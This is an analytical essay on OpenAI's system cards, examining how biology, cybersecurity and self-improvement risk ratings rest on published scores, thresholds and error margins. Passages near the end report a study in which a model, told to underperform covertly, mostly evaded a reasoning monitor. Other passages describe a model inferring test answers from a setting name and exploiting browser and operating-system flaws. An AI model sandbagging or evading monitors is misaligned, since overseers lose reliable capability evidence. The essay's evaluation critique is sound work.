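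It also lacks a randomized comparison like the one in the GPT-4o card. In all four biology tests, the model answers alone, and people take part only to set a baseline. OpenAI could run these tests quickly on many versions of a model, but the tests don't directly measure how much better a novice does with the model's help.

OpenAI explained its cybersecurity rating in enough detail that a reader can follow the reasoning and disagree with it. It built two simulated networks, described them step by step, and ran the models with no help, with hints, and with part of the solution code. Neither model broke into either network without the code. OpenAI concluded from this, and from the models' results on professional hacking challenges, that both models were below High. The explanation is weakest on the hacking challenges. OpenAI considered a score of 59% insufficient but didn't publish the score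 that would have been enough, although it wrote that it compares these results with thresholds under the Framework.

For self-improvement, OpenAI argued that the models did well on short, clearly defined tasks and badly on open-ended ones. o3 reproduced 44% of a set of real code changes by OpenAI staff, and o4-mini reproduced 39%. On PaperBench, o3 scored 18% and o4-mini scored 24%. The card again gives no figure for High.

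OpenAI published 95% confidence intervals but warned that they could be too narrow for small tests, because they account for random variation between repeated attempts at the same problems but not for the choice of problems. It also said several times that its scores were probably lower bounds.

Neither model needed a Safeguards Report, but OpenAI described some safeguards anyway, including a monitor that can block answers about biological and chemical threats. Testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological help and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. When OpenAI ran the monitor on these conversations, the monitor missed four. OpenAI noted that this test didn't simulate attackers who change tactics after being blocked.

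### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent, released on July 17, 2025, was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model from the same family as o3 that can operate a web browser, run programs and read a user's files. OpenAI chose the designation as a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The card sets out OpenAI's threat model (its account of who might misuse the model and how), explains how OpenAI developed that threat model, and includes a classification of dangerous biological information.

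Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) took the same approach to the reasoning version of GPT-5. Its scores for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 barely differ from those for o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. o3 still had the highest score on the test of hands-on knowledge, while GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. ChatGPT agent did best on ProtocolQA but scored below the median expert's 42%, which one version of o3 had beaten in April. OpenAI blocked some websites and checked for cheating in the later run, which may have lowered the scores. The biosecurity group SecureBio also found GPT-5 similar to o3.

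The rating rose from below High to High while the published scores stayed roughly the same. OpenAI explained in the GPT-5 card that the model "remains on the cusp" of High and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". Readers could not have inferred that reason from the scores. The designation is weak evidence about GPT-5 itself, because OpenAI might have made the same choice for this reason if the scores had been somewhat lower.

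In another improvement, the card gives both a threshold for the new troubleshooting test and its source. Scientists recorded 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and wrote three questions about each, describing a mistake and the failed result. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI adopted the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. OpenAI didn't call the baselines on the other four biology tests indicative thresholds, so it remains unclear how much each of them counted.

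In cybersecurity, OpenAI expanded its simulated networks from two to five. In July, it had reported that ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at one of the easier networks. The GPT-5 card, published in August, disclosed that the same model had succeeded once in a new run of 30 attempts, and explained the change. Because a result can depend on the number of attempts, readers needed that explanation to understand why the model failed the test in July and passed it in August.

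OpenAI gave less reasoning about self-improvement in the GPT-5 card than in the o3 card, where it had argued from the difference between short and open-ended tasks. The GPT-5 card introduces the results with a single sentence, which states that GPT-5 improved modestly on all the tests but did not meet OpenAI's High thresholds. The card doesn't specify those thresholds. The results leave little doubt that GPT-5 fell short, at least on the hardest test, where the top score was GPT-5's 2%. That test asked models to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by a day or more.

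The longest new part of the card covers safeguards, and OpenAI introduces it as "a public summary" of its internal Safeguards Report. The summary describes two kinds of misuse that OpenAI wanted to prevent: novices making known biological threats, and experts getting direct help with them. It then describes training, two layers of automatic monitoring, and account bans. The full report contains details that OpenAI considered unsuitable for publication, such as information that might help attackers. By contrast, OpenAI introduces the capability results as "detailed information about the evaluations".

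The table compares the ratings in all six cards and shows when a Safeguards Report was required. The biology row covers all CBRN threats for o1 and deep research, but only biological and chemical threats from o3 onward.

| | GPT-4o | o1 | Deep research | o3 and o4-mini | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2024 | December 2024 | February 2025 | April 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
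| Levels in use | Four | Four | Four | Two | Two | Two |
| Biology | Low | Medium | Medium | Below High | High, as a precaution | High, as a precaution |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Medium | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| Autonomy or self-improvement | Low | Low | Medium | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| Persuasion | Medium, marginally | Medium | Medium | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
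| Safeguards Report | Not part of the beta | Not part of the beta | Not part of the beta | Not required | Required | Required; the card summarizes it |

The cybersecurity and self-improvement rows show most clearly what readers lost in the change. Each rises once, from Low to Medium, and then has three identical entries. In biology, the precautionary designation and the warnings before it gave readers most of the information a scorecard would have.

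### Ratings that rest on an earlier model

As OpenAI released models more often, it began referring readers to cards it had already published. The GPT-5 card refers readers to the ChatGPT agent card for the threat model, the classification of dangerous information and the bug bounty program. In a later addendum for GPT-5.1, OpenAI wrote that the safety measures were largely the same as those in the GPT-5 card. Readers who want to know which threats the GPT-5.1 safeguards address therefore have to consult two older documents.

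This saves repetition and is sensible when little has changed. Problems arise when OpenAI uses an older model's results to support a new model's rating. Whether the inference works depends on the direction of the comparison. If a new model is less capable than one that was correctly rated below High, it must be below High too. If it is about as capable as a model at High, it is reasonable to treat it as High. But if readers know only that it is *no more* capable than a High model, they can't tell whether it reaches the High threshold.

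OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) supports the model's hacking rating by comparing it with other models. GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, is a fast model that normally reasons very little before it answers. OpenAI tested its hacking ability at a much higher reasoning setting than users would get and found that it closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was already rated High, so it treated the new model as High too. The card lists 13 simulated networks and shows whether each of four models passed or failed on each one. GPT-5.5 Instant passed ten, GPT-5.4 Thinking nine, and the stronger GPT-5.5 twelve. Readers can see which networks each model broke into, which is more detail than the "Low" rating on GPT-4o's scorecard gave them.

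The rating also depends mostly on the comparison with the earlier model. OpenAI wrote that even excellent results on all three of its cybersecurity tests are "necessary but not sufficient" for High. A reader who wants to know why results like these warrant a High rating has to find out why OpenAI gave the earlier model that rating.

For self-improvement, OpenAI argued in the other direction, and the card is inconsistent about the evidence. At the start of the preparedness section, OpenAI wrote that "evaluations of final checkpoints" showed no plausible chance of the model reaching High. Further down, it wrote that it had not run the self-improvement tests because GPT-5.5 Instant was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. Both statements could be true if the evaluations were those intelligence tests, but OpenAI doesn't name the tests or give their results, so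 readers can't confirm the comparison behind the rating. The conclusion is very plausible, since a fast model that does poorly on long tasks is an unlikely substitute for a research engineer. But OpenAI promised in section 5.2 of the Framework to publish capability evaluations for each Tracked Category of a major deployment, and it published only a conclusion for this one.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) leaves out more. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further on biology, and offered it to approved research organizations in June 2026. For self-improvement, OpenAI relied on GPT-5.5's rating, which was below High, because the extra training had nothing to do with AI research. That argument is clear enough for readers to judge. For cybersecurity, OpenAI stated only that the model's capabilities were "at or below the level of GPT-5.5". It published no results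 and did not state whether the model counted as High, which the comparison alone can't settle. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's training against harmful cyber requests, so the omission probably matters more for checking the rating than for safety.

On biology, where the new model differed, the same card is more informative about thresholds than the GPT-5 card was. It gives numbers that readers can dispute. In one test, the model sees five similar proteins designed to attach to the same target and has to pick the only one that does. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI proposed 50% as the level of concern, because a biology project has many steps and a low success rate at any one of them can make the whole project fail. In another test, the model designs DNA sequences, and OpenAI would consider its ability significant if it beat a free design tool 80% of the time. The model was well below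 that.

By the autumn of 2026, documents that build on earlier cards had become common. In November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent publications, of which three were addenda and a fourth was an update to two models from the GPT-6 family. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, covers a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. It has its own sections on refusals, jailbreaks, health, factual errors and alignment, but readers also need to consult the Astra card. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) followed four days later. Its preparedness section has separate headings for cybersecurity and self-improvement, which the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card lacked, and several new biology tests, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells.

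Readers who follow these references also need to check whether the older card has changed. In July 2025, OpenAI corrected a freelance programming test and replaced the o3 card's results on it, marking the change with a dated note. In April 2026, it added a section to the o3 and GPT-5 cards. The web version of the o3 card gives its publication date as March 1, 2024, which is more than a year too early, and readers have to open OpenAI's PDF version (2025) to find the right date.

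## Do the published biology scores support the biology ratings?

The published biology scores justify OpenAI's High ratings as a precaution, but they give much weaker support to its conclusion that the same models are below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) is a useful example because it compares a score with an indicative threshold for each of seven biology tests and partly explains where the thresholds came from. It covers the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna, all of which OpenAI treated as High in biology but not Critical.

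### Seven tests and their thresholds

Four of the tests concern the High threshold. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices struggle most with laboratory work, especially unwritten know-how and working out why an experiment failed, so these tests cover those skills. The other three concern the Critical threshold, where OpenAI assumes that designing a new pathogen is an important obstacle. They test related skills in protein and DNA design.

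The scores below are Sol's, except on the tacit-knowledge test, where OpenAI gave a figure only for Terra, the highest scorer of the three.

| Test | Threshold it bears on | Score | Indicative threshold | Where the threshold comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 55.5% | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | High | 43.5% | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists |
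| Tacit knowledge | High | 84.1% (Terra, refusals counted as correct) | 80% | The most common expert answer to each question |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 48.0% | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists |
| AAV capsid prediction | Critical | 0.529 | 0.600 | Advice from experts inside and outside OpenAI |
| Protein binding | Critical | 7.6% | 30% | A survey of 20 outside experts, and OpenAI's own experts |
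| DNA design | Critical | 13.7% | 90% | A survey of 20 outside experts, and OpenAI's own experts |

Each of the 350 questions in the virology test describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. ProtocolQA, which uses published laboratory procedures, and TroubleshootingBench, which uses scientists' own procedures, both ask for written answers.

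AAV is a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells, and the capsid is its shell. OpenAI gave Sol 5,000 variants of the shell with measurements of how well each one packages DNA, and asked it to predict the results for 1,000 more. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the variants in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288. In the DNA test, the model designs sequences that should bind strongly to proteins that control genes. It wins when its sequence beats one from Ledidi, a free design program.

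### How firm are the thresholds?

Comparing a model with strong experts is a sensible way to set a threshold, but the groups of experts were small. Among 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so the threshold for TroubleshootingBench depends on one or two people. Even if OpenAI had picked the 12 at random from a large population of experts, there would be about a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all of them scored below that population's 80th percentile.

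OpenAI has described the 54% threshold for ProtocolQA in two ways. In the o3 card of April 2025, it called the figure the score of the 19 scientists' consensus answers, and in the GPT-5.6 card it calls the figure the 80th percentile of their individual scores. Both descriptions could be correct if the two scores happen to be equal, but a reader can't tell whether one is wrong.

For tacit knowledge, OpenAI set the threshold at the experts' consensus, which is harder to meet than the 80th percentile it used in its other three tests for High. With the 80th percentile, the threshold would have been the 63% given in the o3 card, and GPT-5.4 would have passed with its score of 65%, which was not adjusted for refusals.

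OpenAI gives less support for its Critical thresholds. It calls the one for AAV preliminary. In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, from June 2026, it set the thresholds at 50% for protein binding and 80% for DNA design. By July these were 30% and 90%, and OpenAI didn't mention the change in the biology part of the GPT-5.6 card. It justified both protein figures with the same argument, that errors add up over a project's many steps. The argument is sound but doesn't yield a specific threshold. A five-step project succeeds about once in 400 attempts if each step works 30% of the time, and about once in 32 if each works 50% of the time. The survey of 20 experts presumably helped OpenAI choose, but OpenAI hasn't published the questions or how much the experts disagreed.

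### From three passes to a precautionary High

OpenAI counted the scores on three of the four tests for High as above their thresholds and concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the models as High. It added that further studies of how much the models help people in a real laboratory might change that conclusion.

No published rule connects the number of tests passed to the rating, and the three passes aren't equally good evidence. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, have become saturated. Sol and Terra scored slightly lower on them than the older GPT-5.5, which OpenAI attributes to saturation and noise. Without these two tests, the result would have been one pass out of two.

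"Saturated" is also an odd description of a test on which the best new model scored 48%. It makes sense if many of the remaining questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, or if the grader rejects good answers. But the questions may be fine, and the models may have stopped improving at this kind of troubleshooting. OpenAI doesn't say which explanation it has in mind, though they have different implications for the rating.

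Scores on ProtocolQA, the one test the models failed, have also hardly changed. One version of o3 had already beaten the median expert's 42% in April 2025, and Sol scored 43.5% fifteen months later, although the test conditions changed in between. On virology, Sol is far above the threshold, and it scored higher than any human expert on each of the knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A model that improved so much at explaining failed virology experiments would probably also improve at explaining failed experiments in general, so something about the ProtocolQA questions or their grading may be holding scores down.

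As in the o3 card, the model answers all these questions alone, so none of the four tests directly measures how much the model helps a novice. OpenAI cites earlier wet-lab studies as evidence, but its summary of the reasoning doesn't include their results.

None of this makes the High rating wrong. OpenAI can treat a model as High without definitive evidence if there is a serious possibility that the model has the capability, and the virology result is arguably enough to establish that by itself. The scores may also have had little influence on the rating. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5 as High, partly to prepare for later models, and removing the safeguards from a stronger model would have been surprising.

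### How much difference does the number of questions make?

A score on a short test is a rough estimate of how the model would do on a larger set of similar questions. If p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions, the standard error is the square root of p(1−p)/n. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

Sol scored 43.5% on the 108 ProtocolQA questions. The standard error is the square root of 0.435 × 0.565 / 108, or about 4.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 53%, just below the 54% threshold. Terra scored 84.1% on the 60 tacit knowledge questions. The standard error is about 4.7 points, so the interval runs from about 75% to 93%, which includes the 80% threshold. Terra's pass could therefore easily be luck in the choice of questions. Sol's failure probably isn't, though the threshold is only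 narrowly outside its interval. Sol would have needed about 12 more correct answers to reach the threshold.

The same formula gives an interval of about 50% to 61% for virology, well above the threshold of 31%. For TroubleshootingBench it gives about 40% to 56%, also above the threshold of 36.4%. However, the 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench come in groups of three, each about one procedure. In the extreme case where the answers within each group are always all right or all wrong, the benchmark has only 52 independent questions. The interval then widens to about 34% to 62%, which includes the threshold.

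These intervals depend on several simplifications:

- They treat the questions as an independent random sample from a larger pool of similar questions, which nobody actually drew.
- They assume one attempt at each question. Terra's 84.1% doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 60, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts. That makes the true interval somewhat narrower, by an amount that depends on how consistent the model was.
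- They treat the thresholds as exact, although those come from small groups of experts.
- They accept OpenAI's scoring, including its decision to count Terra's refusals as correct answers.
- The formula is also less accurate for short tests with scores near 0% or 100%, so the tacit-knowledge interval is the roughest.

The intervals also can't account for imperfect elicitation.

### Why zero of three is weak evidence

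OpenAI reported that no score on the three tests for Critical was above its threshold and concluded that none of the models needed to be treated as Critical. OpenAI could treat a model as High based on a suspicion, but ruling out Critical requires evidence that a capability is absent, so it matters much more whether the tests would have detected that capability.

The protein-binding test probably wouldn't have. Only one of the five proteins in each task binds to the target, but OpenAI doesn't tell the model that. The score counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, assuming "pass@4" has its usual meaning. A model told there was one binder could solve about 59% of the tasks (1 − 0.8⁴), almost twice the threshold, by guessing at random each time. A model that picked a random combination of the five proteins each time would solve about 12%. Sol solved 7.6% and GPT-5.5 solved 0.4%.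 The score seems to depend heavily on how many binders the model expects, so a low score is hard to interpret.

OpenAI found a related flaw before it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The name of a setting in the test environment included the phrase "single_true", and some interim versions of the model had inferred from it that there was only one binder. OpenAI described this as the most notable limitation it found in the test, and it retired the test.

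The AAV result is more informative. With 1,000 variants to rank, a rough 95% interval around 0.529 runs from about 0.48 to 0.57, below the threshold of 0.600. But three successive models had nearly identical scores (GPT-5.5 0.528, Sol 0.529 and Astra 0.528), so the limit may come from the data or the tools rather than the models. OpenAI gives no estimate of the best score achievable with the same 5,000 examples. If that score is below 0.600, no model can cross the threshold, however much it knows about viruses.

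Sol scored so far below 90% on DNA design that noise can't explain the gap and better elicitation probably wouldn't close it. The test's relevance is in doubt, though, because it measures whether a model can beat a free program, and an expert with bad intentions could simply use that program.

All three tests also concern only one of the two ways a model can reach Critical, which is by being able to help an expert develop a dangerous new threat. The other is by being able to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI mentions red-teaming and outside testing as further evidence. It summarizes SecureBio's results in the card, and these include some agentic tasks, but it doesn't explain how they bear on the Critical threshold.

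### What an outsider can and can't rerun

A reader could repeat the DNA design test more fully than the others. Its tasks come from the public benchmark Nucleobench, Ledidi is free, and researchers have published the kinds of model that score the designs. The starting sequences are random, so a reader could generate new ones and get a comparable result. FutureHouse, a research organization, has also published the multiple-choice questions that OpenAI adapted for its version of ProtocolQA. A reader would have to turn them into open questions and decide how to grade the answers, which could move the score by several points. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* lists runnable code for a newer suite of biology tests that includes questions about protocols, but scores on that suite wouldn't be directly comparable with OpenAI's.

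Sol scored below the threshold on both tests that outsiders can partly repeat. The three passes that support the High rating come from tests whose questions OpenAI doesn't reproduce. OpenAI says that the tacit-knowledge questions have never been published and that the TroubleshootingBench procedures aren't available online. Withholding them is reasonable, since a model might otherwise learn the answers in training, but it means readers can't check whether the questions are relevant, the answer keys are right, or the tests are saturated.

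Readers also can't reproduce the adjustment for refusals from the card. They would need the model's answers, or at least the number of refusals and OpenAI's rule for what counts as one. OpenAI counts "safe completions", answers that leave out the dangerous part, as refusals, and telling these from merely vague answers takes judgment. The adjustment raised GPT-5.4's score on tacit knowledge from 65%, well below the threshold, to 83.8%, above it.

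Elicitation is even harder to reproduce. OpenAI wrote that it had tried various prompts and tools "where relevant", but didn't specify which ones it used in each test. In an August update to the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities". In the July card, it more accurately called the same kind of result a lower bound. Outsiders also normally have access only to the public version of the model, whose safeguards block some biology questions.

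A reader can't confirm that OpenAI fixed the thresholds before it saw the scores. The Framework calls for this, but the card gives no dates for the thresholds and cites no record of when they were set. The difference between the June and July thresholds didn't affect the outcome for GPT-5.6, because Sol scored below both for protein binding and DNA design. But a model that scored 40% on protein binding would be Critical by the July standard and not by the June one.

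### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI kept the four tests for High and their thresholds, and again counted three passes. It was considering retiring the same two tests that it suspected were saturated. The virology test had shrunk from 350 questions to 322, but its threshold stayed at 31%.

OpenAI now gives two scores for each of these tests, one as measured and one with refusals counted as correct, which is the main improvement for readers. Astra scored 55.78% and 63.11% on virology, and 48.44% and 63.46% on TroubleshootingBench. Without both figures, a reader might have taken the jump from Sol's 48.0% to Astra's 63.46% on TroubleshootingBench as a large gain in ability. OpenAI attributes most of the jump to Astra refusing more often, and the nearly unchanged score before adjustment fits that explanation.

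On ProtocolQA, Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% after the adjustment. Both scores are below the 54% threshold, but the rough interval around the adjusted score, about 36% to 55%, now includes it. This makes Astra's only failure among the four tests less certain, but it does not affect the High rating, which OpenAI had already given.

OpenAI changed the Critical tests much more. It kept AAV and retired protein binding and DNA design. The DNA design test had used another model's predictions as the correct answers, so OpenAI couldn't tell whether a high score would reflect real biology or the other model's mistakes. OpenAI added three tests based on unpublished laboratory data, with thresholds informed by internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

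| New test | What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP2 | How single changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 | How well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the ACE2 receptors of 35 mammals | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid | Which mutations will appear as viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together over 30 days | 9.40 or lower | 13.13 | 12.58 |

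These results are better evidence than the ones they replaced, because the model can't have memorized unpublished data and its answers have to match the results of real experiments. The helpful-only version did about as well as the ordinary one, so refusals don't explain the low scores. OpenAI set the threshold for the phage test partly from the performance of a statistical method that uses mutation patterns in similar experiments, which is a firmer basis than opinion alone.

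OpenAI argues that the SHP2 test is easier than designing something new, because the model sees results for about half of the mutations and only has to fill in the rest. It suggests that a model that does badly on the test probably has limited ability at the harder task. This reasoning can rule out a capability if the harder task requires the easier one. But a designer doesn't always need accurate predictions, because someone who can produce many candidates and test them in a laboratory may succeed even if most of them fail.

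Astra scored 0.0% on the old protein-binding test, but in November OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding across five targets for proteins the models had designed. Designing a protein that binds is a different task from picking the one binder out of five near-identical candidates, and neither amounts to designing a pathogen. Still, anyone who had taken the 0.0% to mean that the models couldn't do useful protein design would have been wrong.

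Astra's scores also reflect its full ability only if it didn't underperform on purpose. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reported that when it told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform covertly. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it deliberately underperformed in the biology tests. But OpenAI relies on low scores to rule out a capability, and it doesn't explain in its biology reasoning why it trusts those scores.

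In September, OpenAI replaced the test that outsiders could most easily repeat with tests that are probably better but that outsiders can't repeat, because the data belong to a company and to academic collaborators who haven't released them. OpenAI usefully disclosed that each new threshold was difficult to set and that it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds.

### What changed with GPT-6.2

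The scores in the GPT-6.2 card, published on November 17, had moved only a little. Mowshowitz read them as a slight decline on the tests for High and a small net gain on those for Critical. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no step change in biological capabilities. OpenAI kept the High rating. Mowshowitz doubted that the models were Critical in biology but wasn't confident they could be ruled out, and he worried that they might recognize tests or underperform on purpose.

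OpenAI had also expanded its account of what keeps a model below the Critical threshold. For GPT-5.6, it had named one important obstacle, the design of new pathogens. For Astra, it added creative ideation, meaning coming up with the idea for a new threat, but none of the four tests measured this directly. For GPT-6.2, it began to evaluate ideas as well as design. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of two exploratory tests. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses only 21 unpublished results, from seven academics, so only a very large difference between models would stand out from noise. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for prediction problems in biology, and the methods are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI also had two experts in pandemic science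 try to draw ideas for new threats out of the model. They judged it weak at producing them, though the details are secret.

A third exploratory test, from Sequitur Research, comes closest to covering the part of the Critical definition that the earlier tests left out. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a way to check the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory, and the model had to operate the instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes without further guidance. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so success would overstate what the model could do in a poorly equipped one. According to a passage Turner quotes, OpenAI doesn't yet have an indicative threshold for this test, so readers can't tell what result would lead it to reconsider its conclusion that the model is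 below Critical.

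## What is published behind the cybersecurity and self-improvement ratings?

OpenAI publishes many results for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but readers can rarely compare the scores with an indicative threshold, as they can for most scores in biology. Its decisions about the Critical level in cybersecurity depend mainly on descriptions of what a model managed to do against real software. In self-improvement, OpenAI concluded in July and September 2026 that its models were below High, but it did not state what score would have counted as High.

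### GPT-5.6 and the High threshold in cybersecurity

For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI ran six cybersecurity tests and sorted them by purpose. Capture the flag and CVE-Bench are relevant to the High threshold, and VulnLMP is relevant to the Critical threshold. The other three, which OpenAI labeled "informational", have no thresholds and only show how the models compare with one another.

OpenAI had replaced its capture-the-flag challenges because models could solve most of the old ones. The new set has 63 public challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026, rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. Sol solved 96.7% of them. OpenAI wrote that all three GPT-5.6 models exceeded its threshold for High, but the text doesn't give the threshold. Sol almost certainly passed, since almost any threshold would be lower than its score. Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and readers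 can't tell from the text by how much it passed.

Because the set is new, readers also can't compare Sol's score with those of GPT-4o and o3 in earlier cards. Even comparing Sol with GPT-5.3-Codex on the new set would be misleading. OpenAI kept the challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex usually failed, and some of those failures were probably bad luck, so an equally skilled model would probably score higher.

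In CVE-Bench, the model attacks real web applications from outside, without their source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward, so the test mainly measures how consistently a model succeeds. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble adapting the rest to its own systems, and it didn't name the six it left out. A model that scored 80% on the 34 could have scored from 68% to 83% on all 40. OpenAI writes that the GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than earlier ones, but again gives no figure for High.

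These gaps matter very little, because OpenAI had already treated three earlier models as High in cybersecurity and nobody would expect Sol to be weaker. Readers have much more reason to examine the claim that Sol was below Critical.

### How VulnLMP ruled out Critical

VulnLMP tests whether a model can carry out long security research projects on real, widely used software, including browsers. The model gets the source code and a system that lets it pursue many lines of investigation at once. It has to decide where to look, discard false leads and try to turn a flaw into a working attack. A separate system verifies the results. A crash counts only as a lead until there is reproducible evidence of a security problem.

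OpenAI reported that Sol kept up research campaigns for several days, found credible flaws in well-defended software and sometimes got partway to an attack. With one flaw, Sol got further than GPT-5.5, which had managed only a crash. But Sol never produced a complete working exploit on its own. According to OpenAI, Sol searched widely enough but lacked the judgment to pick the leads that deserved more work and develop them. OpenAI took the results as evidence that Sol was High but not Critical.

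This account gives no score, and readers can't work one out. OpenAI doesn't name the software or give the number of targets, the number of runs or the amount of computing power. The number of runs matters because the rule-out depends on repeated failure. If a model fails in all of n independent attempts, the highest success rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is about 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100, a difference that matters greatly to an attacker who can make many attempts.

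Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity against any of the projects "in standard configurations", but OpenAI didn't say whether it had succeeded in other configurations. OpenAI also wrote that the campaigns were "supervised and redirected over time". If people did the redirecting, the case for ruling out Critical is stronger, because Sol failed even with help that the definition of Critical excludes.

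The larger weakness is that VulnLMP covers only one of the two ways to reach Critical, finding and exploiting unknown flaws. It doesn't test the other, planning and executing new kinds of attack. OpenAI wrote in the card's overview that Sol and Terra couldn't carry out whole attacks on hardened targets autonomously, but none of its six tests involves attacking an organization's network. The July tests don't include the simulated networks from the GPT-5.5 Instant card, perhaps because GPT-5.5 had already broken into nearly all of them. The closest evidence in the card comes from the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, which are smaller and simpler than real company networks.

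OpenAI didn't describe any VulnLMP runs for Terra or Luna. It argued that both models are smaller than Sol and do worse on proxies such as capture the flag, so ruling out Critical for Sol rules it out for them too. That follows if Sol's rating is right, since a weaker model can't be rated higher. The informational tests also support the conclusion. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, Terra did about as well as GPT-5.5 and Luna about as well as GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had rated both of those models below Critical.

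Still, a mistake about Sol would affect all three ratings. The argument also leaves out price. Someone with a fixed budget can run Luna many more times than Sol, and the Critical definition sets no limit on attempts. That probably doesn't change the conclusion, because more attempts mostly broaden the search, and OpenAI had found that breadth wasn't Sol's main problem.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

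When OpenAI warned on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it gave no scores and named no tests. On August 18, it still called the evidence preliminary. It published the first results on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, together with the determination, and added more in the system card two days later.

The first result in OpenAI's September 1 announcement was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. This benchmark measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. OpenAI discounted the score because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one example from the card, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that.

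OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. It reported that Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and produced far less text. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws. These results are much better evidence than the perfect score, though OpenAI shows the success rates only in a chart.

The strongest evidence comes from tests that OpenAI's own experts supervised. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the task), and asked it to break in. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they couldn't suggest ideas or steer the research. OpenAI reported that Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked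 some of the protections in the public release, and asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

The card says that the first browser had been missing some protections, a detail the announcement left out. OpenAI withheld the names of both products because some systems may still have the flaws.

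OpenAI didn't identify any single result as decisive. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that the evidence "all together" led to its conclusion, and in the card it cited only its evaluations. It also stopped sorting the cybersecurity tests by threshold and labeling some of them informational. The expert-led tests almost certainly counted most, because they come closest to the wording of the Critical definition, which covers unknown flaws, hardened real software and no human help.

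| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6, July | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Solving hacking puzzles | Evidence for High; Sol scored 96.7% | Retired as saturated |
| CVE-Bench | Attacking web applications | Evidence for High; 34 of 40 challenges run | Retired as saturated |
| VulnLMP | Long research projects on real software | Evidence against Critical; no score | Retired in favor of other tests |
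| ExploitBench | Progress in exploiting known browser flaws | Informational | 100%, with slightly different scoring |
| ExploitGym | Turning known flaws into working exploits | Informational | Ahead of Sol; new offline version, no time limit |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Finding and reproducing flaws in JavaScript engines | Informational | Results in a chart; OpenAI changed the grading |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | The same as ExploitBench, with 20 flaws from June to August 2026 | Not in use | Much higher success rate than Sol |
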